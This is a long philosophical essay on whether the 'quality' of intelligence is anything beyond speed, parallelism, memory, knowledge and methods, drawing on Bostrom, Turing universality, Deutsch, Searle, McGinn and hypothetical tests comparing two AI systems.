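# Whether the quality of intelligence is anything more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods

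## What is meant by the quality of intelligence

The quality of intelligence is whatever lets one mind do intellectual work that another cannot, other than an advantage in speed or numbers. Philosophers and AI researchers appeal to it when they argue about machines that might far outdo humans, and people often talk similarly about gifted individuals and the gap between humans and other apes. People disagree about whether it is a property in its own right or a loose name for several more ordinary ones.

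Suppose two people take a test with no time limit. One question asks them to find the one fake coin among twelve, and to say whether it is heavier or lighter than the rest, in three weighings on a balance. One person solves it in an hour. The other works on it every evening for a month and never solves it. Since more time did not help, one might conclude that the solver has a better kind of mind, not just a faster one.

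There are five plainer differences to go through first. Processing speed is the rate at which a mind gets through its steps, and the solver may try and discard arrangements of coins more quickly. Removing the time limit takes away most of this advantage, but not all, because people give up. The number of processors is how many steps can go on at once. For example, six friends could each consider one of the six possible first weighings, from one coin a side to six. Memory covers both what a mind stores and its working memory, the small amount of information it can hold and work on at one moment. The puzzle begins with twenty-four possibilities, since each of the twelve coins might be heavy or light, and someone who loses track of them during the second weighing has to start again. Accumulated knowledge is what a mind has already learned about the world. The solver may have met an easier puzzle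 with nine coins and remember the solution.

That leaves methods, or software. The useful method here is to count the possibilities before weighing anything. A weighing has three outcomes (left side down, right side down, level), so the last two weighings can tell apart at most nine possibilities, and the first must always leave nine or fewer. Weighing five coins against five leaves ten possibilities if the balance tips, and three against three leaves twelve if it stays level. Only four against four works, so a person who knows the method can rule out five of the six possible first weighings by counting. One person can describe this method and another can learn it, as children learn long division.

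The reduction claim is that every difference in the quality of intelligence consists entirely of differences in speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the best-known case for treating the quality of intelligence as a separate category in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as any intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general domains, and he distinguishes three forms of it.

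A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. The simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain that runs as software. An emulation running ten thousand times as fast as a biological brain could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing system. Bostrom imagines a planet called MegaEarth with our communications technology and a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

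Bostrom defines a quality superintelligence as a system "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". He admits that the notion is murky and that nobody has experience of minds above the top of the human range, so he explains it by comparison with animals: such a mind would be at least as far above ours in quality as ours is above an elephant's, a dolphin's or a chimpanzee's. He also points to people who lack one narrow ability, such as recognising simple tunes, while the rest of their mind works normally. From this he infers that there may be talents that no human has and that another mind could have without more computing power than a brain.

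Bostrom compares the three forms of superintelligence by their indirect and direct reach. Indirect reach is what a form could eventually do after building the others. All three are equal in this respect, because any of them could in time develop the technology for the other two. Present-day humanity is equal to them too if it will one day build any of them. Direct reach is what a form can do as it stands. There may be no definite order of direct reach, since much depends on how fast the fast mind is and how good the good one is. Still, it is fairly clear that speed helps most with long chains of sequential steps, and that greater numbers help with work that divides into parts that different people can do and check separately.

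Bostrom thinks quality superintelligence would be the most capable of the three forms "in some vague sense", because it could solve problems that are, for all practical purposes, beyond the direct reach of the other two. These problems would have many interdependent parts and solutions that can't be verified piece by piece, and they might require concepts too deep or complicated for people to find or use. Some art, strategy and science may be like this. For example, Proust wrote *In Search of Lost Time* alone, and Bostrom asks whether an office building full of hack writers could have produced its equal. He also speculates that philosophy has progressed slowly because the human cortex is badly suited to it.

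Any number of hacks probably could not have matched Proust, but the example shows only that numbers are not enough. Proust may also have had a better memory, a closer knowledge of the subject and methods that the hacks lacked, and a defender of the reduction claim would say that his superior quality consisted of these. Elsewhere, Bostrom himself blurs the boundaries. He writes that if the inhabitants of MegaEarth improved their communications far enough, the collective could become a single mind and so a quality superintelligence. At least one way to achieve quality, then, is to combine large numbers with better communication. He adds in an endnote that the line between speed and quality is blurred anyway for AI systems not modelled on the brain.

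### Is quality well defined?

Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, asked more generally how intelligence can be better. She compared this to the ways a baker can improve, which are baking a cake faster, baking more cakes, or baking better cakes. Being a collective does not seem to belong on such a list, since having many members is a means of getting more done or doing it better, while the other two forms describe the improvement itself. Grace also noticed that the forms differ when one tries to quantify them. A person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching side by side would find it only somewhat sooner. It is not obvious what ten times the quality would mean, and quality can improve in several ways that need not share a unit.

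Other readers objected that the definition is circular, because it explains higher quality as being "qualitatively smarter". The proposed fix was to define it as the ability to solve vastly more complex problems. This helps only if there is an independent measure of complexity. If complexity is measured by the number of steps a solution takes, then a mind that handles more complex problems gets through more steps, and the difference in quality is again a difference in speed.

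A second complaint is that "quality" is a catch-all for whatever has no simple measure. Engineers can measure a computer's speed and count computers, but they had no equally routine measure of how well a computer handled language, so language was classed as quality. On this view, the things grouped under quality may have nothing in common except that we lack simple ways to measure them. Lists of what a higher-quality mind would have tend to support this. One such list consists of better rules of thumb, harder concepts, a grasp of more complex relationships, more deeply nested plans, and more control over one's own thinking. Nested plans seem to depend on working memory, and rules of thumb seem to be methods. Another list, of historical advances in quality, includes the number zero, set theory, calculus and Bayes' rule, all of which students now learn from textbooks.

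The word "higher" raises a related worry. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue against linear models of intelligence, which place minds along a single scale. They expect AI to be "strange", with superhuman capacities in some domains and subhuman ones in others. If they are right, it will often make no sense to ask which of two minds has the higher quality overall, but we can still ask why one solves a given problem and the other does not. The coin puzzle raises only this narrower question, which is enough to test the reduction claim.

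Quality may still be real. People could tell hot from cold before anyone had a thermometer, and the mix of things we call quality may include one important property. But pointing to an impressive mind is not enough to show that quality is a separate property. Someone who believes it is has to say what difference between minds would remain after accounting for speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods.

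### A recent version of the reduction claim

Bernard Jennings argues that, apart from speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods, nothing would remain that deserves the name of superintelligence. In his view, researchers who use that word make a category error by treating faster hardware, larger scale and systems that improve themselves as if they added up to a new form of cognition. He calls what they describe "super-equipped intelligence", the same cognitive architecture with better resources and faster execution.

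Jennings defines intelligence as the capacity to resolve incoherence under constraint, or roughly, to make something workable out of incomplete information, limited resources and conflicting demands. He derives eight modes of thought from three types of constraint and four mechanisms for resolving them, and holds that there are no other modes. If so, more computing power changes which outcomes a mind can reach but not the operations it uses to reach them. A mind with all eight modes optimally calibrated would have reached a limit that scaling could not raise.

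The argument depends heavily on the number eight. Three types of constraint and four mechanisms make twelve pairings, so some have to be dropped or merged, and the ceiling is only as well supported as the case for stopping where Jennings stops. Two minds with the same equipment could also presumably differ in how well calibrated they are. Calibration is not speed, processors, memory or knowledge, so it must be either a method or a sixth ingredient. Jennings also concedes more than it may seem. If extra computing changes which outcomes are within reach, then one mind can solve problems that another in practice cannot, which is what Bostrom wanted a word for. Jennings and Bostrom could agree about every outcome and still disagree about whether the difference between the minds is one of kind.

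### Three readings of "reduces"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "reduces", which can carry three different claims.

The weakest form is reduction in principle, where both minds can solve the same problems given unlimited time and memory. Bostrom accepts this. An ordinary person with endless scrap paper can work through any computer program by hand, and so can act as a universal machine, which by that formal standard makes the person equal to all three superintelligences. But Bostrom thinks this standard is wrong for his purposes. Someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to carry out the steps, he says, but presumably still couldn't come up with general relativity.

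Reduction in practice is a stronger claim than reduction in principle. It holds when someone could actually supply enough of one ingredient to make up for the deficit. Suppose a chess program needs a trillion arithmetic steps to choose a strong move. A laptop doing a billion steps a second takes about a quarter of an hour. A clerk with a printout of the program could find the same move, but at one step every ten seconds, without sleep, it would take about 317,000 years. The clerk can therefore solve the laptop's problem in principle but not in practice. A million clerks could finish in about four months if the steps divided evenly among them, and a government might just be able to afford to hire them. But if each step depends on the result of the one before, the extra clerks would not shorten the wait.

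Whether more resources can make up for a difference in the quality of intelligence depends on the problem, the resource and who or what receives it. A program can often run a thousand times faster on hardware that someone already owns, but no one can speed up a brain that much. More resources might therefore easily make up for a difference between two AI systems but not for the same sort of difference between two people.

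The remaining claim, reduction without remainder, is that two minds that match on all five ingredients will do equally well at everything. It concerns what explains a gap in performance, whereas reduction at a price concerns what closes one, and either can hold without the other. Suppose two chess players match on every ingredient, yet one keeps winning. If doubling the loser's thinking time makes the games come out even, a modest increase in time closes the gap, but a lack of time did not cause it. Now suppose the person who solved the coin puzzle differs from the other person only in having a larger working memory. Memory then explains the whole gap, but nobody can close it by enlarging the other person's working memory.

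The claim that the quality of intelligence is nothing more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods depends for its strength on what "methods" covers. If the term covers every fact about how a mind works, then two minds with the same methods and resources are the same in every respect that matters, and the claim is true by definition. The claim could turn out false only if "methods" means teachable methods. What might be left over is then built-in design, the organisation that a mind has before it is taught anything and that instruction cannot change. Bostrom bases his case for quality on such design. He attributes human intellectual achievement to a significant extent to features of brain architecture that come from a genetic endowment other animals do not share.

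## The argument that all general reasoners can solve the same problems

The best general argument for the reduction claim is that built-in design stops mattering once a mind passes a certain threshold. Every mind above the threshold can carry out any procedure that any other mind can, so two such minds can differ only in speed, memory and what they have learned. The argument comes from the theory of computation, where one version of it is a theorem.

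### How one machine can imitate any other

In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary computer that is about as simple as a computer can be. It has an endless paper tape divided into squares, each blank or holding one symbol, and a head that reads one square at a time. At each step the machine reads a symbol, writes a symbol in its place and moves one square left or right, following a fixed table of rules.

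For example, a machine with two rules can add one to any number in binary notation, which uses only the digits 0 and 1. It starts at the right-hand end. If it reads a 1, it writes a 0 and moves one square left. If it reads a 0 or a blank, it writes a 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next one to 1, which gives 1100 (twelve).

A person with a pencil could do the same by looking up each digit in the table, without knowing that the digits stand for numbers, and a machine can do what that person does. A table of rules is a string of symbols, so someone can write it on another machine's tape, next to the number. The other machine needs one fixed set of rules to find the digit that the imitated machine would be reading, look up the matching line of the table, make the change and go back for the next digit. It is called a universal machine because it imitates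 a different machine when given a different table.

A universal machine can imitate any other machine, however it works inside, if someone can write down that machine's condition at each moment and definite rules lead from one condition to the next. If the imitated machine has many processors working at once, the universal machine simulates them in turn and keeps a record for each. Two universal machines can therefore imitate each other, so each can compute anything the other can, though one may take far longer and use far more tape.

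Not every machine is universal. A finite automaton, which has a fixed number of internal states and no tape, can't check whether a row of opening brackets is followed by the same number of closing brackets, because it loses count if the row is long enough. Adding a tape removes this limit, while a second tape or a million more heads would only save time. Some problems, such as working out for every possible program whether it will ever stop, can't be solved by any machine with a tape, however big or fast it is.

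Extending the argument from machines to minds requires a further premise, that a universal machine could do whatever a mind does when it thinks. This is plainly true of an AI that runs on ordinary computers. For brains and aliens, it depends on whether a computer can simulate the relevant physical processes accurately enough. Most people in this debate think it can, although a few, such as the physicist Roger Penrose, believe that human understanding involves something no computer could do.

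### Four versions of the argument

In *The Singularity Is Far*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2008) used the argument against the idea that future AIs would be as incomprehensible to us as we are to dogs. He was discussing Ray Kurzweil's forecast that technology would let people transcend biology by about 2045, and this idea troubled him more than the date, which he thought much too early. He wrote that we might as well expect models of computation as far above Turing machines as Turing machines are above finite automata, and we know there are none. "There is a ceiling to computational expressive power," he wrote. Humans who thought ten thousand times as fast as we do would be impressive, in his view, but we could still understand their history by playing it "in extreme slow motion".

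Michael Vassar, one of Aaronson's readers, objected that if a mind had to know certain mathematics to count as universal, many humans would fall below the threshold with dogs, while Aaronson would be above it with a brain the size of Jupiter. A defender of the argument can avoid this by requiring only the ability to follow written rules with pencil and paper, which most adults can do without knowing any theory of computation.

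The science fiction writer Greg Egan reached a similar conclusion. In *Interview with Greg Egan* (2009), he says that if he had the patience to swap floppy disks all day, he could program his 1988 Amiga 500 to do anything his 2008 iMac could do, apart from responding to outside events in real time. He suspects that, similarly, other beings who have mastered abstract reasoning might think faster than us or have more facts to hand, but would have the same basic tools. Aliens from a billion-year-old civilisation would have plenty to tell us, he says, but with enough patience "and a very large notebook" we could understand it.

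The physicist David Deutsch makes the most ambitious version of the argument in his book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He calls people universal explainers, meaning that they can come to explain anything that can be explained. When Dwarkesh Patel asked him to defend this in the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he divided the case into hardware and software. He said that our brains can run any program, apart from limits of speed and memory, and that we can overcome those limits with whatever technology a faster mind uses. He also doesn't think that special hardware for, say, mathematical insight would give another mind a lasting advantage, because it would only exchange signals with the rest of the brain, and an artificial device could compute the same signals. As for software, Deutsch thinks people already have the one program that matters, the one that creates explanations.

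A looser version of the argument, popular on internet forums, starts from what humans have achieved. We have built aircraft and rockets, which chimpanzees never could, however long they tried. Yet it is hard to name anything comparably useful that a superintelligence could do but human civilisation never could, even given the lifetime of the universe. So perhaps the human brain is universal in the sense that it can eventually learn any real-world subject that another mind can. Nobody has defined this sense of "universal" precisely. The evidence for it also has an obvious weakness, since the things we could never do may include things we could never think of.

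These claims are about different abilities. Aaronson's is about what a mind could compute, Egan's about what it could understand, Deutsch's about what it could discover and explain for itself, and the forum version about what a whole civilisation could achieve. The theorem about Turing's machines directly supports only the claim about computing, and the other three need further support.

In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* (2022), Aaronson defended the concept of superintelligence against Pinker, a psychologist who thinks it no more useful than the concept of superpowers. Aaronson said that we could recognise superintelligence if we saw it, and that he didn't mean "mere memory or calculation speed" but something that exceeded the mathematician John von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann exceeded an average person. This is consistent with what he wrote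 in 2008, because von Neumann and an average person can both follow a program on paper, but that shared ability tells us little about how they compare in insight.

### What it costs to imitate a mind by hand

A language model (an AI system trained to predict text) with 500 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly a trillion steps to produce one word or part of a word, about as many as the chess program took for one move. A person doing one simple sum a second without stopping would need about 32,000 years to complete those steps, and about 32 million years to produce an answer of a thousand words.

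The notebook would have to be about 25 kilometres thick to hold the 500 billion numbers, with a thousand written on each side of every sheet.

If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, they would take about a day and a half to produce the thousand-word answer, and they would all have to give up everything else to do the work of one machine. The argument from universality shows that the quality of intelligence can be reduced in principle to speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods, but it leaves open whether this is possible in practice.

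Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 5*, asked whether a quality superintelligence is really any different from a speed superintelligence. If humans can already carry out any computation slowly, a quality superintelligence would seem to be one that solves the same problems radically faster. One participant in her reading group answered that the two kinds of improvement look different while they are happening. Making a program ten per cent faster shortens all its tasks in the same proportion, whereas improving its solutions can suddenly turn some tasks from hopeless to quick. For example, a program might split a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. If its answers are only guaranteed to come within 20 per cent of the best possible one, it is no use to a customer who needs a guarantee of 15 per cent, however fast it runs. A new version that guarantees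 15 per cent would meet the customer's need immediately.

Another participant replied that the distinction between speed and quality is hard to maintain, because it can depend on whether one looks at the work or at the result. A better method of searching through possible designs gets through them faster, but someone who sees only the finished design may think its maker has become cleverer. Repeating an experiment more often takes only time, but it produces fewer errors, which looks like an improvement in quality.

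### Following the steps without understanding them

Someone can carry out another mind's reasoning on paper without having any of its thoughts, which counts against Egan's claim that we could understand what the aliens knew. The philosopher John Searle made this point about computers in 1980 with a thought experiment called the Chinese Room. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a locked room with an English rule book for answering strings of Chinese characters with other strings. When people outside push questions in Chinese under the door, he follows the rules and pushes back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker, but he still doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

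The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, understands Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head, and there would still be no understanding of Chinese. Some critics think his head would then contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

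The outcome of this argument makes little difference to the comparison between humans and superintelligences, because both sides agree that the man following the rules doesn't understand Chinese. Likewise, a person who spent millions of years working through a superintelligence's reasoning might write down a correct theory and have no idea what it was about. If anyone understood the theory, it would be the superintelligence that the person had been running on paper. A young child could complete tables of formal logic presented as a game with coloured counters, but wouldn't know what the tables were for and couldn't work out the rules again after forgetting them.

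Egan could reply that understanding can come after carrying out the steps. Children often learn to do long division before they see why it works, and mathematicians can check an AI's proof line by line before they see why the theorem is true. The imitated superintelligence could even write a textbook and answer questions. This is a good reply, but it assumes that the theory breaks up into pieces small enough for a human to take in, which universality doesn't guarantee. Harald Striepe, a reader of *Interview with Greg Egan*, suggested that conscious understanding requires a mind to model many relationships at once, which is unlike working through a single stream of instructions.

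If Striepe is right, patience and paper aren't enough for understanding. This would count against Egan's argument, but not necessarily against the claim that the quality of intelligence is nothing more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods, because what the human lacks may be working memory.

### Finding the right program

Even someone who wants only the answer has to know which steps to follow. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* imagined receiving an extremely fast universal computer from a Dark Lord and then giving it to a monkey. The monkey would know that it mostly wanted bananas and mates, but not how to use the computer to get them. The participant expected to do better than the monkey, but still not to know how to make the computer produce a really good plan for improving the world. Bostrom makes the same point about humans with his example of a person with an IQ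 of 85.

In theory, a reasoner could search for an answer without any insight by running every possible program. It would list the programs in order of length, run the first for one step, then the first two for a step each, then the first three, and so on. A program that runs forever can't block the others, and each program eventually gets as many steps as it needs. A reasoner that can recognise a correct answer, as one can with a proof, will eventually find it if some program produces it.

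Blind search fails because there are too many programs to try. There are 2^1000, or about 10^301, programs of 1,000 bits, which is about the length of a twenty-word sentence. The physicist Seth Lloyd estimated in 2002 that the observable universe could have performed at most about 10^120 operations in its history. A mind that can go more or less directly to a good program therefore has an advantage that no amount of speed could give to blind search. Blind search also fails when nobody has a mechanical way of recognising the right answer, as with novels and many theories in physics.

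This objection seems to merit more weight than the Chinese Room because it concerns results and not just understanding. The obvious response is that finding good programs is itself a matter of method. One of Egan's readers mentioned two chess programs, Chessmaster and Rybka, that run on the same hardware. Rybka is about 400 points stronger on the Elo chess rating scale, so it should score roughly ten of every eleven game points against Chessmaster. The whole difference is in the software, and anyone can install the better program.

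If the quality of intelligence is nothing more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and teachable methods, then people who can write a chess program like Rybka must differ from those who can't only in these five things. That might be true, since programmers teach each other a great deal, but it doesn't follow from the fact that both groups could run Rybka by hand.

### Finite memory and human error

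A Turing machine's tape is unlimited, but the memory of any real brain or computer is finite. Strictly speaking, then, no brain or computer is universal, because some programs are too big to fit in it. Pencil and paper give a person extra memory, but only until the paper runs out or the person dies.

A superintelligence would also be finite, and would differ from us only in being able to fit larger programs. That is a difference in memory, which the reduction claim already counts. Finite memory is a good objection to the claim that all general reasoners can solve exactly the same problems, but it doesn't support the idea that quality is something separate.

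Another of Egan's readers objected that, by the same reasoning, earthworms should in theory be able to understand us, since they have neurons as we do. If they can't because our brains are so much more complex, then aliens with still more complex brains might have ways of thinking that we can't grasp. The comparison with earthworms overlooks the threshold the argument depends on, which is the ability to follow written rules. A person can do this and an actual worm can't, even if an engineer might be able to build a universal machine out of worm neurons. The worry about more complex brains is harder to dismiss, because we might be able to follow the aliens' rules without grasping their ideas.

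Human error might seem a more serious problem, since one mistake in a trillion sums can ruin the result. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* who had once imitated a Turing machine in a class thought that even a massive team of people would struggle. He or she compared the task to double-entry bookkeeping, which is painfully slow and full of mistakes. The reply was that people can organize the work so that mistakes don't ruin the result.

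Suppose a person gets each step wrong 5 per cent of the time. If they do each step three times and accept the majority result, that result will be wrong only when at least two attempts are wrong. The chance of this is 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7 per cent. With thirty-five attempts at each step, the chance that any of the trillion steps has a wrong majority falls below 1 per cent. The work would then take about 1.1 million years instead of 32,000.

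The calculation assumes that the mistakes are independent. A person who has misunderstood a rule will get the same step wrong every time, and will need a colleague or a different method to find the error. When mistakes are independent, more time or more people can make the result more reliable. A mind that seems better because it makes fewer mistakes may therefore have an advantage that greater speed and more people could match.

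### Computing and explaining

These objections apply less to Deutsch's version of the argument, because he doesn't think that explaining is just computing. In his view, people explain something by noticing a problem, guessing at a solution, and then criticising and testing their guesses. A brain that could run any program isn't necessarily running one that does this. Deutsch told Patel that even an ape's brain could probably run a fully human mind, so on his account humans differ from apes in having the program.

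Deutsch thinks that people can explain everything, not just many things, because other kinds of universality have arrived in a single jump. Tally marks and similar systems become unmanageable as numbers grow. With ten digits and a rule about what their positions mean, we can write any whole number without having to improve the system again. Deutsch thinks that the ability to explain appeared in humans in the same way.

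The example also shows the flaw in the inference. A system can be universal for one range of things but inadequate for a wider one. Ten digits and a rule about positions let us write every whole number but not, by themselves, fractions or the square root of two. We can easily imagine a mind that is good at explaining some things and incapable of explaining others, and Deutsch would need a separate argument to show that ours isn't like that.

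Differences between people are also a problem for the view that the ability to explain is all or nothing. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24 per cent of Americans in a national literacy survey scored at the lowest level, where people can't do tasks such as totalling a bank deposit slip. He asked whether they could learn to explain quantum computing, and Deutsch said they could. Brain damage does prevent some people from learning, but Deutsch thinks that a difficulty affecting a quarter of the population must be a matter of software. Such people might have to want the knowledge very much and absorb much of the surrounding culture first. He compared them to Brett Hall, who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to go through learning it.

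He may be right about many of them. But if he attributes every failure to learn to a lack of desire or background knowledge, no failure could count against his theory. He would need a way to tell, before the lessons start, whether someone is unable to learn or just unwilling.

The word "software" is also a problem because it can cover both teachable methods and built-in design. Deutsch says that putting a human mind into an ape would require intricate changes to its neurons, and he allows that some human software is genetic, though not necessarily immutable. But a genetic program that no teacher could pass on to an ape is not a teachable method, and is much closer to what this discussion calls built-in design. Deutsch and Bostrom may therefore agree that something inborn lets humans do what apes can't, and disagree about whether anything further of that kind is possible.

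Deutsch's standard for recognising an explainer is also more demanding than a test of problem-solving. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he accepted a test suggested by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in which an AI would have to solve quantum gravity and explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch holds that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations. On this view, a clerk who follows someone else's program for millions of years hasn't explained anything, even if the answer is correct, because the clerk chose nothing after deciding to start.

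### Truths that may be closed to human minds

Several philosophers hold the opposite of Deutsch's thesis. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes between problems, which human minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they aren't. Children learn languages quickly from patchy evidence because they consider only some of the grammars that would fit what they hear, but this restriction makes other conceivable languages hard or impossible for them to learn in this way. Chomsky suspects that our ability to form scientific theories works similarly. A rat can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn at every prime-numbered junction, and he sees no reason to think humans are the only animal without such limits. Jerry Fodor argued similarly in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that if inborn structure limits the concepts a mind can form, there will be thoughts it can't think, however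 long it lives.

Colin McGinn gave this idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't give it an understanding of that theory. McGinn believes that we are closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. We know about consciousness through introspection and about the brain through our senses, and neither lets us observe both. He thinks that we build new concepts by extending those we get from one source or the other, and concludes that we will never form a concept of the property that connects the brain to consciousness.

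The astronomer Martin Rees makes a similar suggestion, that some aspects of reality may be beyond us as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed and memory, computers can make up the difference. If the shortfall is qualitative, he argues, then Rees is claiming that the world isn't explicable, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". Deutsch considers accepting a realm that only superhumans can explain no better than believing in the Greek gods.

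This answer is too quick, because a theory can be beyond a species without being supernatural. Quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees, and a theory that was beyond us might be just as ordinary to some other species. McGinn in fact appeals to closure to avoid the supernatural. He thinks the link between brain and consciousness is perfectly natural and looks like a miracle only because of how our minds work. Deutsch can respond that chimpanzees don't explain anything at all, so their limits don't show that a creature that does explain things would have limits too. But this response relies on his claim that explaining is all or nothing, which Rees and McGinn would deny.

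One of Egan's readers noticed that an argument by the philosopher Donald Davidson could also support Deutsch. Davidson argued that we can't make sense of a way of thinking that nobody could translate into ours, because we would have no grounds for calling it thinking. Thomas Nagel replied in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) by imagining a community of people who never develop beyond a mental age of nine. They couldn't understand general relativity, and a philosopher among them might use Davidson's argument to conclude that there was no such theory to understand. We can see that this philosopher would be wrong, and Nagel thinks other beings might see that we are wrong if we use the argument to deny that anything is beyond our understanding.

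The argument from universality doesn't settle whether some truths are closed to us. Suppose that another species had McGinn's missing concept, and that a very patient human simulated one of its philosophers on paper. The simulated philosopher would write down the true theory of consciousness, and the human could copy it out perfectly and still be unable to understand it. But there is little positive evidence for closure. Nobody can give a full example of a truth that we can't grasp, and centuries without an answer are weak evidence that a question is beyond us. People once thought life would never have a physical explanation, but biochemists have since provided most of one.

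### Falling behind a faster mind

Even if the argument is right, and a human with enough time and paper could work out anything that any other mind could, humans might still end up far behind. A mind that thought ten thousand times as fast as ours would do 80,000 hours of thinking in an eight-hour day, about as much as a person does in a forty-year career. If it ran on ordinary computers, its owners could also make a thousand copies, which together would do a thousand careers' worth of thinking in the same day.

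We could follow the work of much faster minds in slow motion, as Aaronson says, but only after it had happened. Egan makes an exception for events in real time. His Amiga could do all the calculations needed to land an aircraft, but if it took a week, the aircraft would crash. People negotiating or at war with much faster minds would be in a similar position, even if they could understand every move their opponents made.

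Deutsch thinks we could keep up by using the same technology to speed up our own thinking. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a human brain's speed and memory so easily, and at present nobody can. A person can ask a fast computer questions, but then has to read the answers. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours a day gets through 120,000 words, about one long book, which would have to cover the work of a thousand careers.

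## What would show that quality is a separate property

With enough time and paper, any general reasoner could imitate any other. Real minds have limited amounts of both, so whether quality is a separate property in practice depends on how they compare under those limits. It helps to decide what would count as evidence before comparing them.

We can write the chance that a mind solves a particular problem within a time limit as

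P = f(s, n, m, k, a, d)

where s is processing speed, n the number of processors, m memory, k accumulated knowledge, a the methods the mind has learned, and d its built-in design. Katja Grace proposed something close to this in *Superintelligence 5*, when she suggested thinking of a curve, for each task, of how performance rises with each kind of improvement. Such a curve shows what happens to P when one letter changes and the others stay the same.

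If "methods" covers everything about how a mind works, quality has nothing left to describe, and the claim that it reduces to the other factors is true by definition. Suppose two people had read the same books, had equally good memories and used every method anyone could identify in the other, yet one still always beat the other. A defender of the claim could answer that their brains must work differently in some way, and that this is a difference in method.

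If a covers only teachable methods, we can test the claim that quality is nothing more than speed, processors, memory, knowledge and methods. The claim is true if d makes no difference to P once those five are fixed, and false if d makes a difference for at least one problem.

Teaching needs a careful definition for AI systems, since engineers can copy anything. If someone deletes Chessmaster and installs Rybka, the computer plays better chess, but Chessmaster hasn't learned anything. Similarly, overwriting all the adjustable numbers in a language model replaces the model. A lesson should leave the pupil's own design in place, as written instructions and worked examples do. Further training is a borderline case, because it resembles schooling in small amounts but could turn one model into another if there is enough of it.

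If the reduction claim is right, every gap between two minds will close once they have equal resources and the weaker one has learned the stronger one's methods. A single gap that stayed open would refute the claim, while any number of closed gaps would only make it more likely. In practice, though, a defender can attribute an open gap to a method that nobody has found yet.

Built-in design may affect how fast a mind acquires knowledge and methods. Two students may know the same things on the day of an exam even though one studied ten times as long. Comparing them on that day would hide a difference that many people would call a difference in quality. So it is also worth comparing minds with equal experience, whatever they know.

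### Four tests on an invented pair

Suppose two AI systems, Alder and Birch, try the same 100 puzzles with an hour for each. Alder solves 80 and Birch solves 30. Alder runs on chips four times as fast, has twice the working memory, and learned from twice as much text. Their owner wants to know whether Alder also has a better kind of mind.

The owner starts with an exchange test, giving Birch more of one resource to see whether a practical amount lets it catch up. Birch solves 40 puzzles with ten times as long for each, 47 with a hundred times as long, and 51 with a thousand times as long. Doubling its working memory instead brings it to 45, and doubling it again adds only two more. This levelling off counts in favour of a separate quality. If ten times as long had brought Birch to 80, that would have counted against one, at least in practice.

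The result is weak evidence because the owner changed only one resource at a time. Extra hours may be useless to a system that forgets what it tried in the first hour, and extra memory may likewise be useless without the time to fill it. The result also depends on the price of computing, since a gap that is unaffordable to close one year could be cheap to close a few years later. And even when extra resources close a gap, a lack of them may not have caused it. The two chess players' results evened out when the loser had twice as long, but a lack of time may not have been why the loser was losing.

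The owner next matches the two systems' resources by running Birch on chips like Alder's, giving it the same working memory and retraining it on the same text. Birch now solves 58, so resources accounted for 28 of the 50 points between the two systems. If no gap had remained, there would have been nothing for a separate quality to explain. The remaining 22 points could be due to such a quality, but they could also be due to better methods, which the owner hasn't yet matched.

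This test can mislead when two minds have the same resources on paper but can't make equal use of them. OpenAI found an example in July 2026 with ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. In the official test set-up, no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of that game when it was allowed to keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. Its score on the whole benchmark tripled. Anyone who had seen only the official score might have blamed the quality of the model's intelligence, although forgetting caused much of the trouble.

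For a teaching test, the owner studies how Alder solves its puzzles and adds a manual of its methods to Birch's instructions. Birch, which still has the same resources as Alder, now solves 75. Two equally good systems would often differ by five puzzles in a hundred through luck, so the owner sets 2,000 new puzzles of the same kinds. Alder solves 80 per cent of them and Birch 75 per cent, a gap that luck could hardly explain. If the gap had closed, the result would have supported the reduction claim, but the remaining five points are the best evidence so far for a difference in built-in design.

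Even so, the manual may be incomplete. Skilled people often can't say how they do what they do, and Alder may use a method that the owner didn't notice. The test can also mislead in the other direction, if the manual is so specific that it nearly contains the answers. To check, the owner sets 100 puzzles of an unfamiliar kind on which the manual is no help, and Alder solves 60 to Birch's 35. It seems that Birch could use the manual but couldn't have written it. Someone who thinks quality is separate will say that devising methods is the ability in question, and a defender of the reduction claim will say that devising methods is also a method. The only way to make progress is to write a second manual, on how to devise methods, and repeat the test.

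The jump test comes from the participant in Grace's reading group who gave the example of the network-splitting program. Under this test, an improvement is a gain in speed if it shortens all tasks by the same factor, and a gain in quality if it suddenly makes some hopeless tasks feasible.

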